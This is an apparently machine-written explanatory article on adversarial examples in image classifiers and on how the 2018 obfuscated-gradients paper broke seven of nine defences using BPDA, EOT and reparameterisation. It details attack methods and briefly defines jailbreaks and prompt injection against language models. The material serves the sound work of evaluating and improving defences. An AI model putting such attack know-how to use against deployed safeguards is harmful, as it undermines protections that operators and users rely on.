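# The obfuscated-gradients critique and how adversarial robustness claims are tested

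## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that a model labels correctly until an attacker shifts its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They studied image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and found that the same altered picture often fooled several networks with different architectures and training data.

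Researchers have since proposed many defences, meaning ways of training or wrapping a model so that such attacks fail. Many looked strong in their designers' own tests but failed when other people attacked them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that seven of nine defences at one conference had seemed strong because they disabled the signal that standard attacks follow, even though the adversarial examples still existed. Understanding this result and the debate over its meaning requires knowing how robustness is measured.

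### Distance and budget

"Slightly" needs a number. To a model, an image is a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour. An evaluator picks a distance measure $D$ and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make under that measure. Two distances recur in this literature:

$$\ell_\infty:\ \max_i |x_i - x'_i| \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

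Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the total, so the attacker can spend it on a few pixels or spread it thinly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, a common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. (Athalye and colleagues normalise $\ell_2$ by the number of pixels, so their budget of 0.005 is on a different scale from most other $\ell_2$ figures.)

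Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple argument for why changing each value in an image by eight brightness levels is enough to fool a model. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a budget of 8/256 moves the total by $96m$, while turning a single value from black to white moves it by about $m$. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply.

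The small-distance rule is partly a convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues called it "highly limited" as a description of real threats. Someone hiding malware from a detector, for example, can make large changes as long as the program stays harmful. The paper keeps the rule because it makes a claim precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

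### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst allowed change. For a test image $x$ with true label $y$, and a model that answers $c(x')$ on the altered image $x'$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{c(x')=y\}\Big].$$

For each image, the bracket equals 1 if the model answers correctly at every point within the budget and 0 if it gets even one wrong. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives ordinary, or "clean", accuracy.

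Clean accuracy is easy to estimate by running the model on some test images and counting the correct answers. Worst-case accuracy is harder because each image has too many allowed variants to check. If each of an image's 3,072 values can move up to eight levels either way, the image has about $17^{3072}$ variants, a number almost 3,800 digits long. Random sampling helps little, since Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails one time in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials.

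An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. If it finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, the evaluator counts the image as robust, although the search may have missed one. Any attack therefore gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, contrast this approach with proving a lower bound on robustness. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated size alters the output. Such proofs are much harder to obtain, so most published robustness figures come from attacks.

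### Gradients, single steps and PGD

The best searches on images use gradients. Every classifier is trained with a loss $L$, which grows as the model puts less probability on the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per input value, and each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 3,072 entries in one backward pass through the network, so the attacker learns from a single pass which way to change every value.

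Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the cheapest way possible. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the fast gradient sign method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images at a budget of 0.25. The method assumes that the loss rises linearly all the way to the edge of the budget, so where the loss surface curves, the step can land on an image that the network still classifies correctly.

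Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and looks at the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. In its $\ell_\infty$ form it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
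3. Pull back ("project") any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then check whether the model now gives a wrong answer. If not, perhaps restart from another random point.

Their own CIFAR-10 model shows how much the search matters. It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a budget of 8 brightness levels, the same model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

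Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though their evidence covered only the networks they tried. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later found that PGD can stall because of its fixed step size or the usual choice of loss. They retested more than 50 published models with four different attacks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

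### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness holds only under a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The distance and the budget define what the attacker can do. The attacker may want any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular one, which is harder to produce.

Most of the later disputes concern what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence, though Athalye and colleagues withheld only the random draws that some defences make at test time. A black-box attacker can query the model but cannot see its weights or gradients. Because adversarial examples often transfer between models, this attacker can still succeed by training a substitute model on the target's answers, using the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples, and sending those to the target.

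Attacks also differ in how far they take the defence into account. The designer of an oblivious attack does not know that a defence is in place. The designer of an adaptive attack knows the full specification of the defence and targets its particular weaknesses. An attack can use the model's weights without being adaptive. For example, an evaluator who runs stock PGD with default settings has mounted a white-box attack but may not have adapted it to the defence. A static attack is the opposite of an adaptive one, because the evaluator prepares a fixed set of inputs in advance and reuses it against every defence.

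A defence counts as broken when an attack within its own threat model shows that its claimed robustness is false. Carlini and colleagues insist that the attack stay within that threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist only $\ell_2$ changes up to 1.5, then finding small $\ell_\infty$ changes that fool it is useful research, but it does not break the defence.

### Adversarial training

The most durable of the early defences trains a model on the attacks themselves. Mądry and colleagues wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem over the model's weights $\theta$:

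$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the perturbed images. This requires a larger network than ordinary training does, because small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every input.

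The method has improved much since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with Croce and Hein's attacks, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under practically the same budget. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model, and its robust accuracy is still an upper estimate.

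Adversarial training depends on solving the inner problem well. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained against FGSM, which is fast, and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a result can be misleading. It examined a network trained against a similar single-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The network erred on 26.6% of the altered images when the attack was computed on the network itself, but on 36.3% when the images were transferred from a different, undefended network. The transferred attack used less information about the network, so it should not have done better if the white-box search was working well. Training had curved the loss surface sharply around each image, making the gradient there a poor guide to where the errors lay.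 This made the single-step attack less effective but left the network vulnerable.

### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

The general name for this is gradient masking, which covers any condition in which a model's gradients do not help to find adversarial examples that exist. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the category in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their simplest illustration is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by comparing it with stored examples. It offers no useful gradient, but an attacker can build a smooth imitation of it, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. They showed that this substitute-model attack defeats gradient masking more generally, including in a defence Papernot had proposed.

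That defence was defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had proposed the year before. It works on the last stage of a classifier, the softmax, which turns raw scores $z_i$ (the logits) into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high "temperature" $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and uses its probabilities to relabel the training images. A second network of the same shape then learns from those softer labels at the same temperature. The defender sets $T$ back to 1 when using this second network. The softer labels were meant to teach it a smoother function. The success rate of a gradient-based attack that alters a limited number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST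 and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed the gain to smaller gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the first break the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. A network that trains at $T = 100$ compensates by making its logits about 100 times larger; their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, logits this large push the winning probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient, made two smaller changes, and pushed 96.4%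 of MNIST images into a wrong class of their choosing while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network.

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper followed in August, with three new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, whether or not the network was distilled. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found that it had no effect on how far an image had to move before the network erred (a correlation of −0.05). The tiny gradients that had seemed to make the network robust had only made the old attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still did badly against distillation even after the division by $T$.

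In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method, named gradient masking as one cause, and offered a revised version. Carlini and Wagner had already concluded from the episode that evaluators should find out why an attack fails, since the reason may be superficial and a small modification may make the attack work again.

### Attacks on language models

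Similar questions now arise for language models, where the input is text. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that divert it from the user's request. In both cases the attacker can write anything, at any length, so evaluators can't define a worst case within a fixed limit on how much the input changes. They usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Like robust accuracy, this rate depends on how hard someone searched for attacks that work.

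## What the 2018 paper showed about nine defences

Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen papers on defences against adversarial examples accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. They wrote new attacks for nine of the defences. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six to 9% or less and of a seventh to 55%, while the other two withstood them. A lack of effort does not explain the failures, since most of the thirteen papers gave about half their space to evaluation.

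### The attacker and the sample

The attacker in these tests has full white-box knowledge of the classifier and the defence. If a defence makes random draws at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. For example, if a defence resizes each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, the attacker knows the range but not the width the next image will have. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the conditions in which its designers had claimed it was robust, such as a given distance metric and perturbation budget.

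Athalye and colleagues left out two papers whose defences came with proofs, and Tramèr and colleagues' *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which claimed robustness only against black-box attackers. With the nine they examined, that accounts for twelve of the thirteen papers, and they do not name the other. They kept one paper that was not strictly about a defence. Ma and colleagues had studied a statistic that might help detect adversarial examples, and had told Athalye and colleagues that they did not mean it as a defence.

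The first version of the paper, posted online, counted seven of eight defences as relying on obfuscated gradients and reported breaking all seven. The final version counts seven of nine because it adds cascade adversarial training, which the attacks did not break. It also downgrades the result on Defense-GAN from a complete break to a partial one.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attackers attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong answer as a success. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 random images and tried to produce a specific wrong class chosen at random for each, which is harder. They chose this task because ImageNet has many closely related classes, and they thought that mistaking a German shepherd for a Dobermann meant little. Each attack ran for between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps. They also reproduced the designers' original results using the designers' own, weaker attacks. This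 check should catch a faulty copy of a defence, but it failed to do so for stochastic activation pruning.

### What goes wrong with the gradient

Athalye and colleagues traced the seven failures to obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by the defence's design. They distinguish this from masking that a network learns during training, as the network trained on single-step attacks did.

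Most of the seven defences process the image before classifying it. If $g$ is the processing and $f$ the classifier, the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. By the chain rule, the gradient that a standard attack follows is then a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big) \;=\; J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

The factor on the right belongs to the ordinary classifier and is as informative as before. The problem is $J_g(x)$, the matrix of rates at which each output of $g$ changes with each input. It can fail in three ways, each with its own remedy: it can be zero or undefined, vary randomly between runs, or be a product of so many matrices that it becomes vanishingly small or enormous.

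### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A defence shatters gradients when one of its steps has no useful derivative, such as rounding, or introduces numerical errors. A mathematically differentiable step can also shatter gradients if following its derivative does not raise the loss overall.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally in the forward pass, so that the attacker sees what the defended model really does. Only in the backward pass, when computing the gradient, does the attacker replace $g$ with a smooth stand-in $h$ that behaves similarly. Many defences of this type clean or compress an image and return something close to the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1, can then serve as the stand-in:

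$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker passes the image through the defence, computes the gradient of the classifier alone at the defence's output, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image.

A one-pixel example shows why this works. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.42, the defence rounds it to one decimal place, and the classifier outputs "cat" if the rounded value is below 0.45. The attack budget is 0.05. The defence rounds 0.42 to 0.4, and the classifier correctly outputs "cat". Changing the pixel slightly, say to 0.43, still gives 0.4 after rounding and leaves the loss unchanged, so the true gradient is zero and PGD stays at 0.42. With the identity as the stand-in, the attacker ignores the rounding in the backward pass and finds that the loss rises with the classifier's input. The attack therefore moves the pixel to 0.47,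 the edge of the budget. In the next forward pass, the defence rounds 0.47 to 0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong, which shows that there was an adversarial example within the budget that PGD had missed.

BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because the stand-in is only approximate, which makes each step slightly inaccurate. Keeping the real defence in the forward pass also mattered. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence, PixelDefend, and was many times less effective against another, thermometer encoding.

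### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences randomise the image or the network at test time. The gradient then changes from run to run, and an attacker who computes it once learns how to fool a version of the model that may never appear again. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017, aims at the average over all the versions instead. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the attacker tries to raise the expected loss, whose gradient is

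$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x))\big).$$

The attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes the gradient through each, and averages the gradients. This requires knowing the distribution of transformations but not which one the defence will draw, as the threat model allows.

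Suppose that for one pixel the gradient is −1 in 70% of draws and +3 in the other 30%. An attacker who relies on a single draw will usually lower the pixel. But the mean is $0.7 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 3 = +0.2$, so raising the pixel increases the loss on average. PGD makes the problem worse because its usual form keeps only the sign of the gradient. With one draw per step, the attacker will move the pixel the wrong way in 70% of steps, and taking more steps will not help. If the attacker instead averages the draws before taking the sign, the direction will be right about 62% of the time with ten draws and about 84% with a hundred.

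### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

The remaining problem arises when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next, for instance by running an optimisation loop on every image. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to multiply together one factor for each step. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 would make it about 190 million times larger.

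Reparameterisation takes the loop out of the calculation. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves as they are:

$$x = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z)\ \text{ for all } z.$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of over images directly. Since the loop leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, the defended model's output is $f(h(z))$, and the gradient has to pass only through $f$ and $h$.

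### The nine results

The table gives the results for each defence on its own unless noted. The claimed figures come from the designers' own tests, and those in the last column come from Athalye and colleagues' attacks. The $\ell_2$ budgets are on the per-pixel scale that Athalye and colleagues use.

| Defence | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 50%; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training |
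| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | none (proposed as a detector) | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | over 60%, on a different $\ell_2$ scale | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 76.7% at half this budget | 0% (0.1% in a 2020 correction) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 32.8% at a slightly larger budget | 0% |
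| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 92% to 99%, depending on the classifier | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 16% | 15% |

Rows with different datasets are not comparable, because MNIST is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10, and ImageNet is much harder. Several designers recommended combining their defence with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues said in their conference talk that they had not usually tested such combinations, and that some were worse than adversarial training alone.

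### Defences with no useful derivative

Thermometer encoding was one of those cases. Buckman and colleagues designed it in response to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of $l$ ones and zeros, where entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent cannot work on the image.

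Buckman and colleagues knew this and built their own iterative attack for the encoded inputs. Against that attack, a network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy, or 80% if they also trained it on adversarial examples from the same attack. But their paper also reported that adversarial examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the 80% to 67%, a sign that the iterative attack was weak.

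Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing each entry of the code in the backward pass with a ramp that starts at the same threshold:

$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

With the encoding alone, accuracy then fell to 1% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training as well, it fell from 80% to 30% in the final paper (20% in the paper's first version). Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training without the encoding, scored 47% in the same tests, so adding the encoding had lowered accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack that Buckman and colleagues used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

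Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, regarded the missing derivative as an advantage. They tried five ways of altering an image before classification: cropping and rescaling it, reducing each colour value to three bits, compressing it as a JPEG, deleting random pixels and filling them in with the smoothest image that fits the rest, and "quilting". Quilting rebuilds the image from patches, five pixels square, taken from a database of a million clean ones. Guo and colleagues wrote that the strength of the last two methods lay in their "non-differentiable nature and their inherent randomness". They argued that such a transformation would be hard to attack even for someone who knew it.

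"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" did not test its five defences against an attacker who knew about them. In its "gray-box" experiments, the attacker had the classifier's weights but did not know that the images were being transformed. Athalye and colleagues beat cropping and rescaling with EOT and the other four transformations with BPDA, replacing each transformation with the identity function when computing gradients. This works even for quilting, because a quilted image is close enough to the original. Accuracy with the strongest of the defences fell to 0%.

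Ma and colleagues' detector relied on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a statistic about how an image's neighbours are spaced. Take a batch of clean images, and let $r_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, measured in the activations of one layer of the network. Then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

Ma and colleagues found that LID was much higher for adversarial examples than for normal images. They also tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to the attacker's loss. It never succeeded, even with no limit on how much it could change the image. Athalye and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack's search got stuck, since an unlimited attacker can turn any image into any other. The penalty's gradient gives a direction relative to the current nearest neighbours, which may not be the ones the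 attacker should aim for.

The attack that worked was simpler and ignored the detector. Athalye and colleagues generated high-confidence adversarial examples, which the classifier puts in the wrong class by a wide margin. At a budget of only 0.015, these cut accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. (Counting the examples it caught as successes for the defence gives about 5%, which is probably the source of the figure in the table, although the table gives the larger budget.) In this case an oblivious attack beat an adaptive one, so designing an attack around a defence does not guarantee that it will be strong. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was also ineffective against adversarial examples transferred from a different network.

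### Randomised defences

Random resizing and padding looked hard to attack because it can change an image in so many ways. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each ImageNet picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. They considered attackers who did not know about the randomisation, attackers who assumed one fixed pattern, and attackers who tried to beat 21 patterns at once. They wrote that taking all the patterns into account was "computationally impossible" and might not converge.

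Under the 21-pattern attack, Inception-v3, a standard network, still classified 32.8% of the images correctly when the attack took a single gradient step, and 62.9% when it used Carlini and Wagner's iterative method. Oddly, the more thorough search did less damage. Part of the reason may be that Carlini and Wagner's method looks for the smallest change that works, while the single-step attack makes the largest change allowed. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack had overfitted to its fixed set of patterns.

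EOT avoids both problems because the attacker samples fresh patterns at every step instead of enumerating all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues used it to bring the 32.8% accuracy down to 0%. Their perturbation budget was 0.031, smaller than the single-step attack's budget of about 0.039, and they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten of ten runs. This result applies to the randomisation alone. Xie and colleagues' best model, which put the same random layers in front of an adversarially trained network, came second of 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition. That model had kept 86.1% accuracy under the 21-pattern attack with Carlini and Wagner's method.

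Stochastic activation pruning randomises the inside of the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off a random selection of units in each layer, sparing the most active ones. If unit $j$ has activation $h_j$, the defence makes $r$ draws from the layer and picks unit $j$ each time with probability $p_j$. The unit survives if at least one draw picks it, which happens with probability $q_j$:

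$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

The defence divides the surviving activations by $q_j$ to keep the average activation the same. On CIFAR-10 the pruned network classified 83.3% of unaltered images correctly and 76.7% under an iterative attack with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step of this attack. When they computed the same kind of attack on the unpruned network instead, the pruned network's accuracy fell to 50.8%. They attributed the difference to iterative attacks on the pruned network being noisier and taking much more computation. Even so, the lower accuracy shows that the attack computed on the pruned network missed adversarial examples that existed.

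In the 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues also averaged over ten draws per step, corrected a numerical instability that made the gradients explode, and reported an accuracy of 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. That result was wrong, or at least applied to a different defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's copy of the defence left out a step in which the original averages the network's output over many random passes. Without that averaging, Carlini had to double the number of draws $r$ to bring accuracy on clean images back up to about 83%, which weakened the defence. The 2018 attack did not work against the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it reached its target class for less than half of the images, and Dhillon and colleagues' original accuracy claim stood.

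Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. Adversarial examples computed on the unpruned network reached their target class on the pruned one 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did. They therefore tried BPDA, with pruning in the forward pass but not in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031. The original conclusion still holds, but for two years it was based on an experiment that did not support it, and the error was found only because both groups had published their code. Dhillon and Carlini also caution that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

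### Defences that rebuild the image

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN are both meant to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that looks more like the training data. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a generative model that predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it. The defence changes each pixel value in turn to the most likely one under the model, within 16 brightness levels of the original, then passes the "purified" image to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each value by up to 8 levels, an ordinary network behind PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack that Song and colleagues tabulated. Their headline figure of 70% was for an adversarially trained network behind PixelDefend.

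Song and colleagues did consider an attacker who targets the whole system. They tried this attack themselves by writing the purification as one very deep network and differentiating through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned the images it had started from. Running it on 100 images took about ten hours on one graphics processor. They took this as one of three reasons to believe that such adversarial examples are hard to find, though they also released their code and invited others to try.

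PixelDefend's purified images are close to the originals, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, treating purification as the identity function when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 9% on a random sample of 500 test images. When the classifier was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, PixelDefend added no robustness.

Defense-GAN held up better than any of the other broken defences, although the reason is not one that its designers gave. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, start from a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of random numbers $z$ into a realistic image. To classify an image $x$, the defence searches for the $z$ whose output is closest to it,

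$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2,$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. On MNIST, four classifiers with this defence kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack.

Samangouei and colleagues argued that the loop protects the model because an attacker has to carry the gradient back through every step of it. Under a white-box FGSM attack, one classifier was 98.8% accurate when the loop had 200 steps and 94.7% accurate when it had 25. In their black-box tests, where the attacker does not differentiate through the loop, adding steps beyond a certain point lowered accuracy because the loop began to reproduce some of the adversarial noise. The two sets of tests used different settings, but the contrast is what one would expect if the longer loop mainly damaged the attacker's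 gradient.

Reparameterisation suits this defence well, with the generator as $h$. Athalye and colleagues searched for an adversarial example among the generator's own outputs by solving

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. This succeeded for every image. The average change was 0.0027 on their $\ell_2$ scale, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defence. So even a Defense-GAN that carried out its search perfectly would have been easy to fool.

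The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly. Given an image that the generator can produce exactly, it still tends to settle on a slightly different one, and this small shift is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving the 55% accuracy in the table. The first version of their paper had listed 0%, based on the idealised attack. Much of the remaining accuracy therefore seems to be an accident of the imperfect search, and a better attack might still remove it. In their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN as a challenge for others.

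### The two that kept their claims

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training changes the classifier's weights but adds nothing between the image and the classifier, so the network remains differentiable and PGD runs on it just as it would on an undefended one. Differentiability alone does not rule out gradient masking, since the network trained on single-step attacks was differentiable too. But Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against a many-step attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on it work some of the time, as they should if the gradients are sound. They measured 47% accuracy under attack, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, so their attacks did no better than the designers' own. They also noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training only on $\ell_\infty$ changes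 gives limited robustness to changes under other distance measures.

Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. They train one network, generate adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack, and add these to the training data for a second network. While training the second network, they generate further examples only with single-step attacks, and they train it to give similar raw scores to the clean and altered versions of an image. At a budget of 0.015, they claimed an accuracy of 16%, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Mądry and colleagues' method keeps over 70% at the same budget. Na and colleagues' claim held up because they had run Carlini and Wagner's attack properly and published the low accuracy they found.

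## The case for judging a defence by its strongest attack

Athalye and colleagues hold that a strong defence has to withstand every attack its threat model allows, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, so its accuracy under weaker attacks is weak evidence of robustness. By that standard, cascade adversarial training, which roughly kept its claimed accuracy of 16%, did better than thermometer encoding, which fell from a claimed 50% to 0%.

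### What a successful attack refutes

Athalye and colleagues stated their conclusion narrowly. They kept to each paper's threat model, so their attacks showed that "the claims of defenses' security were incorrect". Those claims were specific figures, such as the 46% accuracy reported for PixelDefend.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, but they do not claim that the techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They write that some versions may well improve robustness, but that anyone who claims this needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support it.

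Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, concluded that many defences "provide no benefits in true adversarial robustness". Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and called some of those tested only on MNIST "entirely useless" on CIFAR-10. They described only one of the ten as "not completely broken". It runs the network many times with random units switched off and checks whether the answers agree. To evade it on CIFAR-10, they had to change the images about five times as much as before, though the changes were still invisible to a person.

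Refuting a defence's reported accuracy under attack doesn't by itself show that the defence adds no robustness. To show that, an attack has to lower the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended model under attack, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding without adversarial training.

### One success and any number of failures

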